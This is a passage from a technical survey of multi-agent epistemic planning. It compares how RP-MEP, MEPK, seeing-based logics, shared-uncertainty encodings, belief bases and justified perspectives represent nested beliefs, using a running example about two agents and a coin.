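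The two results differ only because Bob believes that the coins match, and expressing this belief takes an "or" (both heads or both tails). If a database lists only separate facts, revision and update both remove the opposite of the new fact, if it is there, and add the new one. Such a database can therefore use a single operation for both. Muise and colleagues use update throughout, even when an agent discovers a mistake.

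### Entries without "or"

Lakemeyer and Lespérance, in *Efficient Reasoning in Multiagent Epistemic Logics* (2012), introduced the kind of database that this planner uses. Its entries are *restricted modal literals* (RMLs), which have one of four forms:

r ::= p | ¬p | □i r | ◇i r

An RML is thus a string of belief operators followed by an atom or its negation. For example, □Bob ◇Anne ¬h is an RML, but □Bob (□Anne h ∨ □Anne ¬h) is not. A *proper epistemic knowledge base* (PEKB) is a finite set of RMLs, all assumed to be true. Lakemeyer and Lespérance suggest using one in a film recommendation service, where an entry might record that agent 2 believes agent 3 considers it possible that agent 4 likes a certain film.

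The negation of an RML is another RML, formed by swapping □ and ◇ throughout and negating the atom at the end. For example, the negation of □Bob □Anne h is ◇Bob ◇Anne ¬h. If two neighbouring operators belong to the same agent, the KD45 principles make the outer one redundant, so the planner stores □Anne ◇Anne h as the equivalent ◇Anne h.

After this shortening, the only way to derive one RML from another is to weaken □ to ◇, which the consistency principle D allows. The entry □Bob □Anne h therefore implies three others: □Bob ◇Anne h, ◇Bob □Anne h and ◇Bob ◇Anne h. An entry with *k* boxes implies 2ᵏ RMLs, including itself.

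A set of formulas is *logically separable* if everything that follows from them together already follows from one of them alone. Allowing "or" in the formulas breaks this property. For example, □Bob p and □Bob (¬p ∨ q) together imply that Bob believes q, but neither does alone.

Leaving out "or" is not quite enough, however. Muise, Miller and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Reasoning With Consistent Proper Epistemic Knowledge Bases*, showed that separability also depends on principle D. A two-agent version of their counterexample has these entries:

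- □Anne ◇Bob p
- ◇Anne □Bob p

Without D, an agent may have no arrows. The first entry could then be true merely because Anne has none, and the second merely because Bob has none in the world that Anne considers possible, so neither entry alone implies ◇Anne ◇Bob p. The two together do imply it, because Anne considers some world possible by the second entry, and Bob considers p possible in that world by the first. With D, every agent has at least one arrow from every world, so each entry implies ◇Anne ◇Bob p on its own.

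Lakemeyer and Lespérance did not assume D, so their program had to combine entries into a normal form before it could answer questions quickly. The length of this normal form can be exponential in the depth of nesting. With D, a program can handle each entry separately. It can compare a question with the entries one at a time, which takes time proportional to the number of entries multiplied by their depth. Or it can compute everything that each entry implies and store the result, called the *closure*. The closure of entries of depth *d* can be 2ᵈ times as large as the original database, but each question about an RML then takes a single lookup. The planner uses the closure because it checks the conditions of actions many times during a search.

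### What an action adds and deletes

Muise and colleagues call their planner RP-MEP, for "restricted perspectival multi-agent epistemic planning". It plans from the point of view of one agent, the *root agent*, and every entry is something this agent believes. The planner therefore omits the root agent's □ from the front of each entry and does not count it towards the depth limit. If Anne is the root agent, the entry h means that Anne believes the coin shows heads, and □Bob h means that she believes Bob believes it.

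If neither h nor ¬h is in the database, Anne has no opinion about the coin. If neither □Bob h nor its negation ◇Bob ¬h is in the database, she does not know whether Bob believes heads. If instead both ◇Bob h and ◇Bob ¬h are in the database, she believes Bob has no opinion.

An action has a precondition, which is a set of RMLs that must all be in the database, and a list of conditional effects. The effect (γ, φ) means that if every RML in γ is in the database before the action, φ will be there afterwards. An effect can also remove φ, so the root agent stops believing it.

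Let P be the closed database before the action. The planner computes three sets.

| Set | Effects that contribute | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Q, to add | (γ, φ), with all of γ in P | φ and everything φ implies |
| R, to delete | "Drop φ if γ", with all of γ in P | φ and everything that implies φ |
| U, to delete because of uncertainty | (γ, φ), with no negation of a condition in P | ¬φ and everything that implies ¬φ |

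Writing ¬Q for the set of negations of the formulas in Q, the new database is

P′ = (P \ (R ∪ U ∪ ¬Q)) ∪ Q.

The planner first deletes the formulas in R and U and anything that contradicts the additions, then adds Q. Muise and colleagues' preprint shows the implications in R and U in the opposite direction, but its appendix and its rules for translating actions both delete any formula that implies the dropped one.

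When an action removes a belief, the planner must also delete any stronger entries that imply it. For example, if Anne stops believing ◇Bob h, the planner must also delete □Bob h, which would otherwise imply ◇Bob h again. Weaker entries can stay. Suppose the database contains □Bob □Anne h and its closure, and an action removes □Bob ◇Anne h. The planner deletes □Bob □Anne h and □Bob ◇Anne h but keeps ◇Bob □Anne h and ◇Bob ◇Anne h.

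The set U covers effects that may or may not occur. In an example adapted from Muise and colleagues, Anne tells Bob that the coin shows heads, and he believes her if he thinks she is honest. Let t stand for "Anne is honest" and h for "the coin shows heads". The effect is ({□Bob t}, □Bob h), and there are three cases.

| Anne's database contains | Result |
|---|---|
| □Bob t | Add □Bob h and ◇Bob h; delete ◇Bob ¬h and □Bob ¬h |
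| ◇Bob ¬t | No change |
| Neither | Delete ◇Bob ¬h and □Bob ¬h, and add nothing |

In the last case, Anne does not know whether Bob trusts her. If she previously thought he believed tails, he may now believe heads or tails, so she no longer has a view about what he thinks. If she thought he had no opinion, the entry ◇Bob h stays in the database, because he will consider heads possible whether or not he trusts her.

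Miller and Muise (2016), in *Belief Update for Proper Epistemic Knowledge Bases*, showed that a program can compute this kind of update in polynomial time. They also showed that if the old database is consistent, the update satisfies the first six of Katsuno and Mendelzon's eight postulates for rational updates. The other two concern formulas with "or". One of the six requires the result to be consistent whenever the old database and the new information are each consistent. An agent in the database therefore cannot end up believing everything unless an action's effects contradict one another.

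### The coin story in Anne's database

With Anne as the root agent and a depth limit of 2, the database has only 14 possible entries: two about the coin, four about what Bob believes about it, and eight about what Bob believes Anne believes. The table shows the database after each step of the story. The middle column lists the entries that no other entry implies.

| After | Strongest entries | Entries they imply |
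|---|---|---|
| Start | ◇Bob h, ◇Bob ¬h, □Bob ◇Anne h, □Bob ◇Anne ¬h | ◇Bob ◇Anne h, ◇Bob ◇Anne ¬h |
| 1. Anne peeks and sees heads | h, ◇Bob h, ◇Bob ¬h, ◇Bob □Anne h, ◇Bob □Anne ¬h | ◇Bob ◇Anne h, ◇Bob ◇Anne ¬h |
| 2. Anne announces heads | h, □Bob h, □Bob □Anne h | ◇Bob h, □Bob ◇Anne h, ◇Bob □Anne h, ◇Bob ◇Anne h |
| 3. Anne secretly turns the coin | ¬h, □Bob h, □Bob □Anne h | The same four |
| 4. Bob looks and sees tails | ¬h, □Bob ¬h, □Bob □Anne ¬h | ◇Bob ¬h, □Bob ◇Anne ¬h, ◇Bob □Anne ¬h, ◇Bob ◇Anne ¬h |

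In step 1, the action adds h because Anne sees heads. Bob knows that she has looked, so the action also adds ◇Bob □Anne h and ◇Bob □Anne ¬h. The planner deletes the old entries □Bob ◇Anne ¬h and □Bob ◇Anne h, which contradict the new ones. The database cannot store Bob's belief that Anne knows which side is up, because expressing it requires an "or".

In step 2, the precondition is h, so Anne can announce only what she believes. The effects are □Bob h and □Bob □Anne h. Adding these effects and their closure removes every entry in which Bob considers tails possible, or considers it possible that Anne does.

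**Step 3.** The action has two conditional effects, ({h}, ¬h) and ({¬h}, h). Only the first applies, so the planner replaces h with ¬h. The entry □Bob h stays in the database because no effect of the action mentions Bob and the entry does not contradict ¬h, since a belief can be false. Unlike product update, this does not copy the old world, and the database would not grow even if Anne secretly turned over ten coins.

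In step 4, Bob opens the box and comes to believe whatever Anne already believes about the coin. The effects are ({h}, □Bob h) and ({¬h}, □Bob ¬h), with a matching pair for □Bob □Anne. Since ¬h is in the database, the planner adds □Bob ¬h and □Bob □Anne ¬h with their closure, six formulas in total. Their negations are exactly the six old entries about Bob, so the planner deletes those entries. Under ordinary product update, the same observation left Bob believing everything.

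Up to step 3, the database agrees with the Kripke structures from the original story on every RML up to depth 2. In step 4 it does better than they do, although it does not represent how Bob explains his mistake. In the plausibility model he decided that Anne had lied, but here he draws no conclusion about her honesty unless the modeller adds an effect for it.

Anne can also use the database to reason as if she were Bob. *Planning Over Multi-Agent Epistemic States* (Muise, Belle et al., 2015) describes an operation called *projection*, which keeps only the entries that begin with □Bob and removes that operator. After step 3, this gives h, □Anne h and ◇Anne h. Anne can then plan from these entries, using the actions as Bob understands them, to find out whether Bob would think he had a plan. In a Kripke structure, the corresponding step is to designate the worlds that Bob considers possible.

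### Translating beliefs into plain facts

RP-MEP translates the task into classical planning and passes it to an existing planner, which searches for the plan. Each RML up to the depth limit becomes one plain fact. The classical planner treats "□Bob h" as only a name, so it has no rule that Bob cannot believe both h and ¬h. The translation therefore has to add the logical consequences of each effect to the action.

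| Rule | If an effect... | The translation also creates an effect that... |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | adds φ | deletes ¬φ under the same conditions |
| Closure | adds φ | adds everything φ implies under the same conditions |
| Removal | deletes φ | deletes everything that implies φ under the same conditions |
| Uncertain firing | adds φ under conditions γ | deletes ¬φ unless the negation of some condition is in the database |

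The rules also apply to the effects they create. Suppose the modeller writes that Anne's announcement adds □Bob h. Closure creates a second effect that adds ◇Bob h. Consistency then creates two more, which delete ◇Bob ¬h and □Bob ¬h. The translation creates these effects before the search starts, so the planner then only looks up, adds and deletes facts.

The number of effects can grow quickly. The smallest version of Grapevine, the problem about sharing secrets, takes fewer than 100 lines in RP-MEP's input language. Muise and colleagues converted the translated version for MEPK, a planner that makes some of these inferences itself but not those about uncertain firing or who notices an action. The converted version was more than 12,000 lines long.

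#### Who notices an action

It would be tedious to write down by hand what every witness learns from every action. The modeller can instead give each action a condition μi for each agent i, and the translation assumes that i notices the action's effects if i believes μi. From each effect (γ, φ), it creates the effect

({□i c : c in γ} ∪ {□i μi}, □i φ).

If agent i believes the conditions of the original effect and notices the action, i will believe its result. A similar rule covers deletions. Muise and colleagues call this *conditioned mutual awareness*.

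Let b again mean that Bob is looking, and let it be his condition for the turn of the coin. The effect ({h}, ¬h) then produces ({□Bob h, □Bob b}, □Bob ¬h). If Anne believes that Bob believes the coin shows heads, there are three possibilities.

| Anne's database contains | What happens to □Bob h |
|---|---|
| □Bob b | □Bob ¬h replaces it |
| □Bob ¬b | It stays |
| Neither □Bob b nor ◇Bob ¬b | The planner deletes it, because Bob may have seen the turn |

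For the secret turn, the modeller can set the condition to "never", and the translation creates no effects for Bob.

The translation applies the rule at every level of nesting within the depth limit, so it also gets the mirror example right, which the original mA∗ does not. In that example, Bob is watching in a mirror, but Anne believes he is not looking. With an outside observer as the root agent, applying the rule first for Bob and then for Anne gives an effect that changes □Anne □Bob h to □Anne □Bob ¬h only if □Anne □Bob b is in the database. That formula is absent, so Anne still believes that Bob believes heads, while Bob now believes tails.

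The translation never applies the rule for deletions to an agent's beliefs about its own beliefs, because this could add contradictory beliefs. Suppose that after an action Anne may or may not believe h, so the planner should forget both □Anne h and its negation. If the rule were applied to Anne herself, it would add that she does not believe she believes h, and also that she does not believe she lacks that belief. After shortening, these become ◇Anne ¬h and □Anne h, which contradict each other.

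An agent's awareness of an action also covers either all of its effects or none. In step 1, Bob sees Anne look but does not see the coin. If he were aware of the action, Anne's learning h would produce □Bob h, so the modeller must turn awareness off and write Bob's two effects by hand.

The rules can produce those two effects if the root agent is an observer who knows how the coin lies. The modeller then writes the peek as two conditional effects, ({h}, □Anne h) and ({¬h}, □Anne ¬h), as in Muise and colleagues' problem about a secret in an envelope, and makes Bob aware of the peek. Uncertain firing turns the first conditional effect into "delete ◇Anne ¬h unless the coin is known to show tails". The awareness rule for deletions turns that deletion into "if Bob considers heads possible, he considers it possible that Anne believes heads". The second conditional effect gives the same result for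 tails.

### What the translation guarantees

Muise and colleagues prove that their translation is sound and complete. For actions with one outcome, this means that a sequence of actions is a plan for the original task exactly when the corresponding sequence is a plan for the translated one (Klassen, Muise and McIlraith, *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, 2023).

The "original task" is already a database task, with the progression rule and depth limit described above. The theorem establishes that the translation follows this rule correctly, but not that the rule's predictions always match those of event models. It assumes that the modeller's description is consistent and that the classical planner is sound and complete. Muise and colleagues stated a stronger version in 2015, in which the planner finds a plan exactly when the plan works in every KD45 structure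 that fits the initial description. They left out the proof for lack of space, and the later paper compares the translation only with database progression.

The output is an ordinary planning task, so other classical planning tools can work on it. Klassen and colleagues use this to add preferences about beliefs. For example, a robot that has to move an object from the living room to the kitchen might prefer that the people in the house know where the object is. Klassen and colleagues translate each preference as they would a goal, then use an existing method to turn unmet preferences into costs. A standard planner can then look for the lowest-cost plan.

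### Actions with several possible outcomes

Anne does not know what she will see when she peeks, so a single list of effects cannot describe the action. RP-MEP lets an action have several outcomes, each with its own list of effects. Exactly one outcome occurs, and the root agent immediately observes which one.

| Outcome of the peek | Added about the coin | Added about Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Anne sees heads | h | ◇Bob □Anne h, ◇Bob □Anne ¬h |
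| Anne sees tails | ¬h | ◇Bob □Anne h, ◇Bob □Anne ¬h |

The translated task then belongs to *fully observable non-deterministic* (FOND) planning, for which planners also exist. Its solution is a policy, which here assigns an action to each database the root agent may reach. In the earlier branching plan, where Anne peeks and then announces what she saw, the policy's choice of announcement depends on whether the database contains h or ¬h.

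Questions work the same way. In Muise and colleagues' example, asking agent i whether the lights are on has two outcomes, one for each belief i might hold. If i may have no opinion, the modeller needs a third outcome that adds ◇i p and ◇i ¬p, where p means the lights are on.

This kind of planning assumes *fairness*, meaning that if an agent keeps taking the same action in the same situation, every outcome will eventually occur. Muise and colleagues acknowledge that this is false for questions, since a person who is asked the same thing again will probably give the same answer. It is also false for the peek. If Anne sees tails, she will see tails again the next time she looks, but the planner treats every peek as a new chance to see heads. If her goal were to believe that the coin shows heads, "peek until it shows heads" would count as a strong policy, meaning one that always reaches the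 goal. The modeller can prevent this by adding a fact such as "Anne has not looked yet", which the peek requires and then deletes.

### Facts that everyone always knows

The translation needs many facts even for small problems. With *n* agents, *p* atoms and a depth limit of *d*, there are

2p × (1 + 2n + (2n)² + … + (2n)ᵈ)

This count of RMLs includes strings that repeat an agent. Each atom can be plain or negated, and each position in the string can hold □ or ◇ for any of the *n* agents.

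Much of this is unnecessary, because some facts, such as the layout of a building, are always known to everyone. The modeller can mark the atoms for these facts as *always known*. The planner then treats their truth values as common knowledge and stores no beliefs about them.

In Grapevine, treating 34 atoms as always known reduces the number of facts from 22,932 to 4,436, the total that Muise and colleagues report. With eight agents and a depth limit of 2, each of the eight secrets takes 2 × (1 + 16 + 256) = 546 facts, or 4,368 in all. Each always-known atom takes only two facts, one for the atom and one for its negation. Of these atoms, 24 record which agent is in which of three rooms, nine record which rooms are connected, and one records whether the problem has been set up.

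Always-known facts can change during a plan, but only under conditions that are also always known. Otherwise, agents could become unsure about those facts. In the coin story, "the box is open" could be always known, but h could not. "Bob is looking" could be always known only if nobody is ever wrong about it, which rules out the mirror example.

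## What do belief databases leave out, and at what cost can it be restored?

After Anne peeks at the coin, Bob believes that she knows which side is up, although he doesn't know which side it is. A Kripke structure represents this with two worlds. A PEKB cannot store the formula □Bob (□Anne h ∨ □Anne ¬h) because its entries contain no "or". It also cannot store common knowledge or beliefs nested beyond its depth limit. Other formalisms can represent each of these, but they usually give up something else or require more computation at every step of the search.

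### Knowing that Anne knows

The closest a PEKB can come to recording that Bob is sure Anne knows whether h is the pair of entries ◇Bob □Anne h and ◇Bob □Anne ¬h. Both are also true if Bob only suspects that Anne may have looked. In that case he also considers it possible that she has no opinion, but a PEKB can't store the formula for this, ◇Bob (◇Anne h ∧ ◇Anne ¬h), because it has an "and" inside his belief. No RML, however deeply nested, is true in one of these situations and false in the other. If Bob would ask Anne only when he is sure that she knows, the planner therefore cannot work out when he would ask.

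The gap also prevents reasoning by elimination. In *A general multi-agent epistemic planner based on higher-order belief change*, Wan, Fang and Liu (2021) use a problem in which two agents start in the middle of three rooms and look for two boxes, each of which is in the left or right room. An agent who finds that a box is not in the left room can conclude that it is in the right one, but only if the planner can store "left or right". To write the problem for RP-MEP, Wan, Fang and Liu had to state at the start where each box was.

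A modeller can partly fill the gap by hand, by adding an atom k that means "Anne knows which side is up". □Bob k is then an ordinary entry. But the planner does not connect k to Anne's beliefs, so the modeller must add the right change to k to every action that affects Anne's view of the coin. Muise and colleagues accept this extra work. Classical planners generally do not allow "or" in their states, and even if they did, compiling belief formulas that contain it would take double-exponential time.

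They also report that "knowing whether" is by far the most common kind of "or" in their applications. For example, someone who sees a colleague look at the clock learns that the colleague knows whether it is past midnight. In 2016, Tim Miller and colleagues extended PEKBs with an operator for "knowing whether". It lets us write □Anne h ∨ □Anne ¬h as KWAnne h, so Bob's belief after the peek is □Bob KWAnne h, which is again a plain string of operators.

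If a belief database can also express "knowing whether" (KW), a program can no longer treat each entry separately. Suppose the database contains □Bob KWAnne h and □Bob ◇Anne h. Together, but not individually, they imply □Bob □Anne h, because someone who has a definite view and considers heads possible must believe heads. RP-MEP depends on entries not combining in this way, and in 2021 Muise and colleagues still listed "knowing whether" as future work for the planner.

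### Storing arbitrary formulas

MEPK keeps the idea of a belief database but accepts any KD45 formula that does not use the common knowledge operator. It plans from the viewpoint of a third person who directs all the agents, and its plans can branch on what they observe. It converts every formula into a normal form based on the *cover* operator:

∇i {φ₁, …, φₖ} = □i (φ₁ ∨ … ∨ φₖ) ∧ ◇i φ₁ ∧ … ∧ ◇i φₖ

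A cover lists the kinds of world that agent i considers possible. Each of those worlds must fit at least one item on the list, and each item must fit at least one of those worlds. The state after Anne's peek is

h ∧ ∇Anne {h} ∧ ∇Bob {h ∧ ∇Anne {h}, ¬h ∧ ∇Anne {¬h}}.

Bob's two items correspond to the two worlds of the Kripke structure. If he only suspected that Anne had looked, his cover would have a third item, ∇Anne {h, ¬h}, for the worlds where she has no opinion.

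This is an example of an *alternating cover disjunctive formula* (ACDF). An ACDF consists of one or more terms joined by "or". Each term combines plain facts with at most one cover per agent, and the items in a cover are themselves ACDFs. "Alternating" means that no agent's operator appears directly inside another of that agent's operators.

To convert a formula, MEPK relies on equivalences such as

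□i φ ∧ ◇i ψ = ∇i {φ, φ ∧ ψ}.

If Bob believes that the coin is old (o) and considers heads (h) possible, the formula is ∇Bob {o, o ∧ h}. The first item, o, allows worlds where the old coin shows tails.

Conversion can make formulas much longer, because MEPK has to multiply out every "and" of "or"s. For example, (p₁ ∨ q₁) ∧ … ∧ (p₁₀ ∨ q₁₀) becomes 1,024 terms. In the worst case, a formula of length *l* grows to a length on the order of 2 to the power *l*². The exponent quadruples for each place where an agent's operator is directly inside another operator of the same agent. Even in the box problem, the statement that two agents and two boxes are each in exactly one of three rooms takes 3⁴ = 81 terms.

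MEPK does most of this work before the search begins. For a fixed set of background facts, checking a formula's consistency then takes time proportional to the formula's length, because MEPK can examine the items of a cover one by one.

#### A cheaper test for repeated states

A planner should detect when it reaches a state it has already visited, but testing whether two ACDFs are equivalent is intractable. MEPK therefore uses *strong entailment*, which has a stricter requirement for one cover to entail another.

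| Relation | Each item of the first cover must entail | Each item of the second cover must follow from |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | The "or" of all the second cover's items | Some item of the first |
| Strong entailment | One particular item of the second cover | Some item of the first |

A program can check strong entailment by comparing items in pairs. The time this takes is proportional to the product of the two formulas' lengths and doubles with each level of nesting.

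The test misses some equivalences. The covers ∇Bob {p, q, p ∨ q} and ∇Bob {p, q} mean the same thing, but p ∨ q entails neither p nor q, so MEPK treats them as different states and may search from both. The repeated search takes extra time but cannot make MEPK miss a plan, because the test never treats two different states as the same. MEPK uses an exact test for preconditions and goals.

#### Revision and update

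MEPK revises its formula after communication or sensing and updates it after an action that changes the world, a distinction that a list of separate facts cannot make. Suppose again that Bob believes two coins match but does not know whether they show heads or tails. If p and q mean that the first and second coins show heads, his belief is ∇Bob {p ∧ q, ¬p ∧ ¬q}.

| What happens | Operation | What MEPK does | Result |
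|---|---|---|---|
| Someone tells Bob that the first coin shows heads | Revision | Keeps only the items consistent with p | ∇Bob {p ∧ q} |
| Bob watches someone place the first coin heads up | Update | Makes p true in every item | ∇Bob {p ∧ q, p ∧ ¬q} |

If no item is consistent with the new information, revision changes all of them. When Bob opens the box at the end of the coin story, his only item, h ∧ ∇Anne {h}, becomes ¬h ∧ ∇Anne {¬h}, and his beliefs stay consistent. Wan and colleagues prove that both operations give a consistent result if every alternative in the old and new formulas is consistent.

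Storing "or" also preserves information when the planner cannot determine whether an effect occurs. Suppose Anne tells Bob that the coin shows heads, and the planner has no information on whether he trusts her. RP-MEP deletes whatever may no longer be true. MEPK instead splits its formula into two cases joined by "or", one where Bob trusts her and now believes heads, and one where he does not and his beliefs stay the same. If the planner later receives the information that Bob trusts her, it can infer that he believes heads.

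With *n* uncertain effects there can be 2ⁿ cases, although Wan and colleagues say their test problems usually needed no splitting. They introduced the splitting rule in the 2021 paper to correct a fault in the 2017 version.

These operations have a weaker justification than product update. Wan and colleagues define them as rules for rewriting formulas, and their proof relating the results to Kripke structures applies only to formulas in which every cover has a single item. It applies to □Bob (p ∨ q), where the "or" joins plain facts, but not to the beliefs that a PEKB leaves out, such as Bob's belief about Anne after the peek.

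It is also unclear whether communication calls for belief revision or belief update. When someone tells Bob a fact about an unchanged world, he should revise his beliefs. But Bob's beliefs have then just changed, which is a reason for Anne to update her beliefs about them. Wan and colleagues use revision throughout and leave the question open.

### Common knowledge

After Anne announces that the coin shows heads, that fact is common knowledge, and a Kripke structure represents it with one world. RP-MEP can treat a fact as common knowledge only if everybody always knows it. MEPK has a *constraint*, a formula without belief operators that is common knowledge throughout the plan. The constraint can contain "or", as in "each box is in exactly one room", but it cannot change.

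For an announcement, the modeller has to list nested beliefs up to some chosen depth. If agent i tells agent j that p, Wan and colleagues suggest an effect such as

□j p ∧ □i □j p ∧ □j □i p ∧ □i □j □i p ∧ □j □i □j p.

The tests of belief databases did not include the muddy children puzzle, because it depends on public announcements creating common knowledge. Liu and Liu have since extended the approach to include it.

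#### Storing what agents see

Storing common knowledge takes much less space if the database records what agents see instead of what they believe. *A Simple Account of Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning* (Cooper, Herzig and colleagues, 2016) uses atoms such as SAnne h, which means "Anne sees whether the coin shows heads". SBob SAnne h means that Bob sees whether Anne sees this. A state is a set of such atoms, and any atom not in the set is false, as in classical planning.

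In this logic □ stands for knowledge, which follows from sight. For any atom α,

□i α = α ∧ Si α and □i ¬α = ¬α ∧ Si α.

Nested knowledge reduces to atoms in the same way. For example, □Bob □Anne h is equivalent to h ∧ SAnne h ∧ SBob h ∧ SBob SAnne h.

After the peek, the state contains h, SAnne h and SBob SAnne h, but not SBob h. Bob knows that Anne knows which side is up, but he doesn't know it himself. Preconditions and goals can use "or" freely, because every atom is either in the state or not. In the gossip problem, where friends share secrets by telephone, a call between i and j has one conditional effect per secret, which makes both know the secret afterwards if either knew it before.

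The 2016 logic covers only what individuals see. A fuller version, EL-O, adds atoms JS α, which mean that everyone jointly sees whether α is true. Common knowledge of h is then written h ∧ JS h, so Anne's announcement only has to add JS h. Deciding whether a plan exists remains PSPACE-complete, as in classical planning.

In exchange, the logic loses most other uses of "or". Cooper and colleagues show that □i (p ∨ q) is equivalent to □i p ∨ □i q when p and q are different atoms. In this logic, someone who learns by looking that one of two facts is true also sees which one. The logic therefore cannot represent a father who knows that his parcel is at one of three post offices but doesn't know which.

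Agents also cannot have false beliefs. After the announcement, Bob sees whether the coin shows heads. If Anne then secretly turns it over, h becomes false, and the formulas above imply that Bob knows it shows tails, although in the story he should still believe it shows heads. The modeller could make the action remove his sight of the coin, but then he would have no belief about which side is up.

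### Deeper nesting

RP-MEP needs a plain fact for every RML up to its depth limit, even if the problem never uses it. The table shows the number of facts needed for eight agents who each have one secret, as in the Grapevine problem, excluding the always-known facts. Shortening strings in which the same agent appears twice in a row reduces this number only slightly.

| Depth limit | All RMLs | RMLs after shortening | "Sees whether" atoms after shortening |
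|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| 1 | 272 | 272 | 72 |
| 2 | 4,368 | 3,856 | 520 |
| 3 | 69,904 | 54,032 | 3,656 |
| 4 | 1,118,480 | 756,496 | 25,608 |
| 5 | 17,895,696 | 10,590,992 | 179,272 |

Each extra level multiplies the number of RMLs by about 16. "Sees whether" atoms use only one operator per agent and no negations, but their number still grows about sevenfold with each level.

In *Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, Klassen, Muise and McIlraith (2023) mention only this weakness of RP-MEP. They adopt RP-MEP's inferences unchanged. They argue that many useful preferences about beliefs are shallow, and all their experiments use a depth limit of 1.

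MEPK has no fixed limit on the depth of beliefs. It stores only the formulas that the initial state and the actions supply, so a single belief of depth 5 needs one formula instead of millions of possible entries. Muise and colleagues acknowledge that this is an advantage over their own planner. But MEPK's tests take longer as formulas get deeper, and the modeller must still write the effects of each action to the depth that the goal requires.

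### Shared uncertainty at the start

A planner can also store the possible initial states instead of belief formulas. Filippos Kominis and Hector Geffner (2015) assume that all agents start with the same uncertainty about the world and notice every action. Agents may sense different things, but each knows what the others are sensing.

For every possible initial state, the planner tracks which atoms would be true now if the plan had started there. For each agent and each pair of initial states, it stores whether the agent can tell the two apart. In the coin example, the planner needs to store only four facts.

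| After | Is h true if the coin started as heads? | Is h true if it started as tails? | Can Anne tell these cases apart? | Can Bob? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Yes | No | No | No |
| Anne peeks while Bob watches | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bob learns whether Anne believes heads | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anne turns the coin in front of Bob | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All these are plain facts, so a classical planner can do the search. After the second row, the planner can evaluate □Bob (□Anne h ∨ □Anne ¬h) by checking both cases that Bob cannot tell apart. In each case, Anne either believes h or believes ¬h, so the formula is true. Beliefs can nest to any depth and contain any combination of "and" and "or".

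Reasoning by elimination works too. Wan and colleagues describe how this method solves a version of the box problem with four rooms in a row.

1. Both agents start in room 2, where there are no boxes. Agent 1 goes to room 1 and agent 2 to room 3.
2. Each of them looks for both boxes.
3. Agent 1 learns whether agent 2 knows that box 1 is in room 3. Agent 2 learns whether agent 1 knows that box 2 is in room 1.

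If neither agent has found box 1, agent 1 can conclude that the box is in room 4, which nobody has visited. The same sequence of actions works wherever the boxes are, so the plan does not need branches.

The number of facts grows with the square of the number of initial states. With *m* initial states, *p* atoms and *a* agents, there are

p × m + a × m(m − 1)/2.

Ten coins in closed boxes have 1,024 possible arrangements. Representing them takes 10,240 facts about the coins and another 523,776 for each agent. The number of facts never grows during the plan, unlike the number of worlds in a Kripke structure.

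The method belongs to both families because its planner searches through lists of plain facts, and those lists describe a Kripke structure. The worlds are the initial states, and each agent's arrows connect the worlds it cannot tell apart. An action changes the facts at each world or removes arrows, but never duplicates a world. *Multi-Agent Belief Base Revision* (Lorini and Schwarzentruber, 2021) accordingly describes the method as planning with simple event models that keep the problem decidable.

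No agent can turn the coin secretly here, because everyone notices every action. Nobody can acquire a false belief either, since an agent can never rule out the actual case. The approach therefore suits problems in which agents share information openly, but not problems that involve deception.

### Working out beliefs when needed

RP-MEP needs so many facts because it computes the consequences of every belief in advance. A program can instead store fewer facts and derive a belief only when a precondition or goal mentions it.

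Lorini and Schwarzentruber give each agent a finite *belief base* of formulas that it explicitly believes. The formula △i α means that α is in agent i's base. Formulas in a base may contain "or" and refer to other agents' bases. A state consists of every agent's base and the true atoms. Agent i considers another state possible if every formula in i's base is true there, so a program can derive the arrows of a Kripke structure from the bases. The formula □i φ, which here covers both implicit and explicit beliefs, is true if φ is true in every state i considers possible.

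After the peek, Bob's base contains △Anne h ∨ △Anne ¬h. In every state he considers possible, Anne's base contains h or ¬h, so □Bob (□Anne h ∨ □Anne ¬h) is true. The database therefore needs only one formula to represent this belief, which a PEKB cannot store.

An action revises one agent's base and leaves all the others unchanged, so communication can be private. If the new formula conflicts with the old ones, the program finds all the largest sets of old beliefs that are consistent with the new formula and keeps only the beliefs found in every set. Suppose Bob believes that two coins match and that the first shows heads, then learns that the second shows tails. He could keep either old belief but not both, so he drops both. Each agent can also have *core* beliefs that never change, and it rejects any information that contradicts them.

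Derivation takes time because evaluating one formula is PSPACE-complete, whereas RP-MEP looks up a fact. Planning as a whole is still in PSPACE, as classical planning is. The published actions change only beliefs, though Lorini and Schwarzentruber expect changes of fact to be easy to add. Common knowledge is limited to a fixed constraint, much as in MEPK. The definition also does not guarantee positive introspection. If Bob's base contains h but nothing about his own base, he believes h without believing that he believes it.

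The *justified perspective* model of Guang Hu, Tim Miller and Nir Lipovetzky keeps the sequence of plain states so far and a rule that determines what each agent can see in each state, rather than storing beliefs. To evaluate □Bob h, a program works out Bob's perspective, which gives each variable the last value he saw, and checks whether h holds there. To evaluate □Bob □Anne h, it works out Anne's perspective from within Bob's.

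Suppose Bob looks at the coin, sees heads and turns away, and Anne then flips it over. Bob still believes the coin shows heads, because that is the last value he saw. When he looks again, tails replaces heads, and his beliefs remain consistent. Beliefs about other agents' beliefs can be nested to any depth, because the program computes only the beliefs that the problem asks about.

However, the planner must be able to call an external program while it searches, which ordinary classical planners cannot do. The treatment of "or" is also incomplete. A variable that Bob has never seen has no value in his perspective, so the model can evaluate even "the coin shows heads or it does not" as unknown. Hu and colleagues have extended the model to common belief.

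In the basic model, agents expect things they cannot see to stay as they were. A predictive version (2026) lets them extrapolate instead. If Bob sees a robot 2, 4 and then 6 metres away at successive steps before he turns his back, he can expect it to be 8 metres away at the next step.

The table compares these formalisms with event models. "As written" means that beliefs can be as deep as the formulas that the modeller supplies.

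| Formalism | "Or" inside beliefs | False beliefs | Private actions | Common knowledge | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kripke structures with event models | Any | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unlimited |
| RP-MEP | None | Yes | Yes | Always-known facts only | Fixed limit |
| MEPK | Any | Yes | Yes | Fixed constraint only | As written |
| EL-O | "Knows whether" only | No | Yes, but outsiders can only become unsure, not mistaken | Yes, for atoms | As written |
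| Kominis and Geffner | Any | No | No | Yes, since every action is public | Unlimited |
| Belief bases with explicit beliefs | Any | Yes | Yes | Fixed constraint only | As written |
| Justified perspectives | Partial | Yes | Yes | In an extension | Unlimited |

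## Which approach performs better on benchmarks and in working systems?

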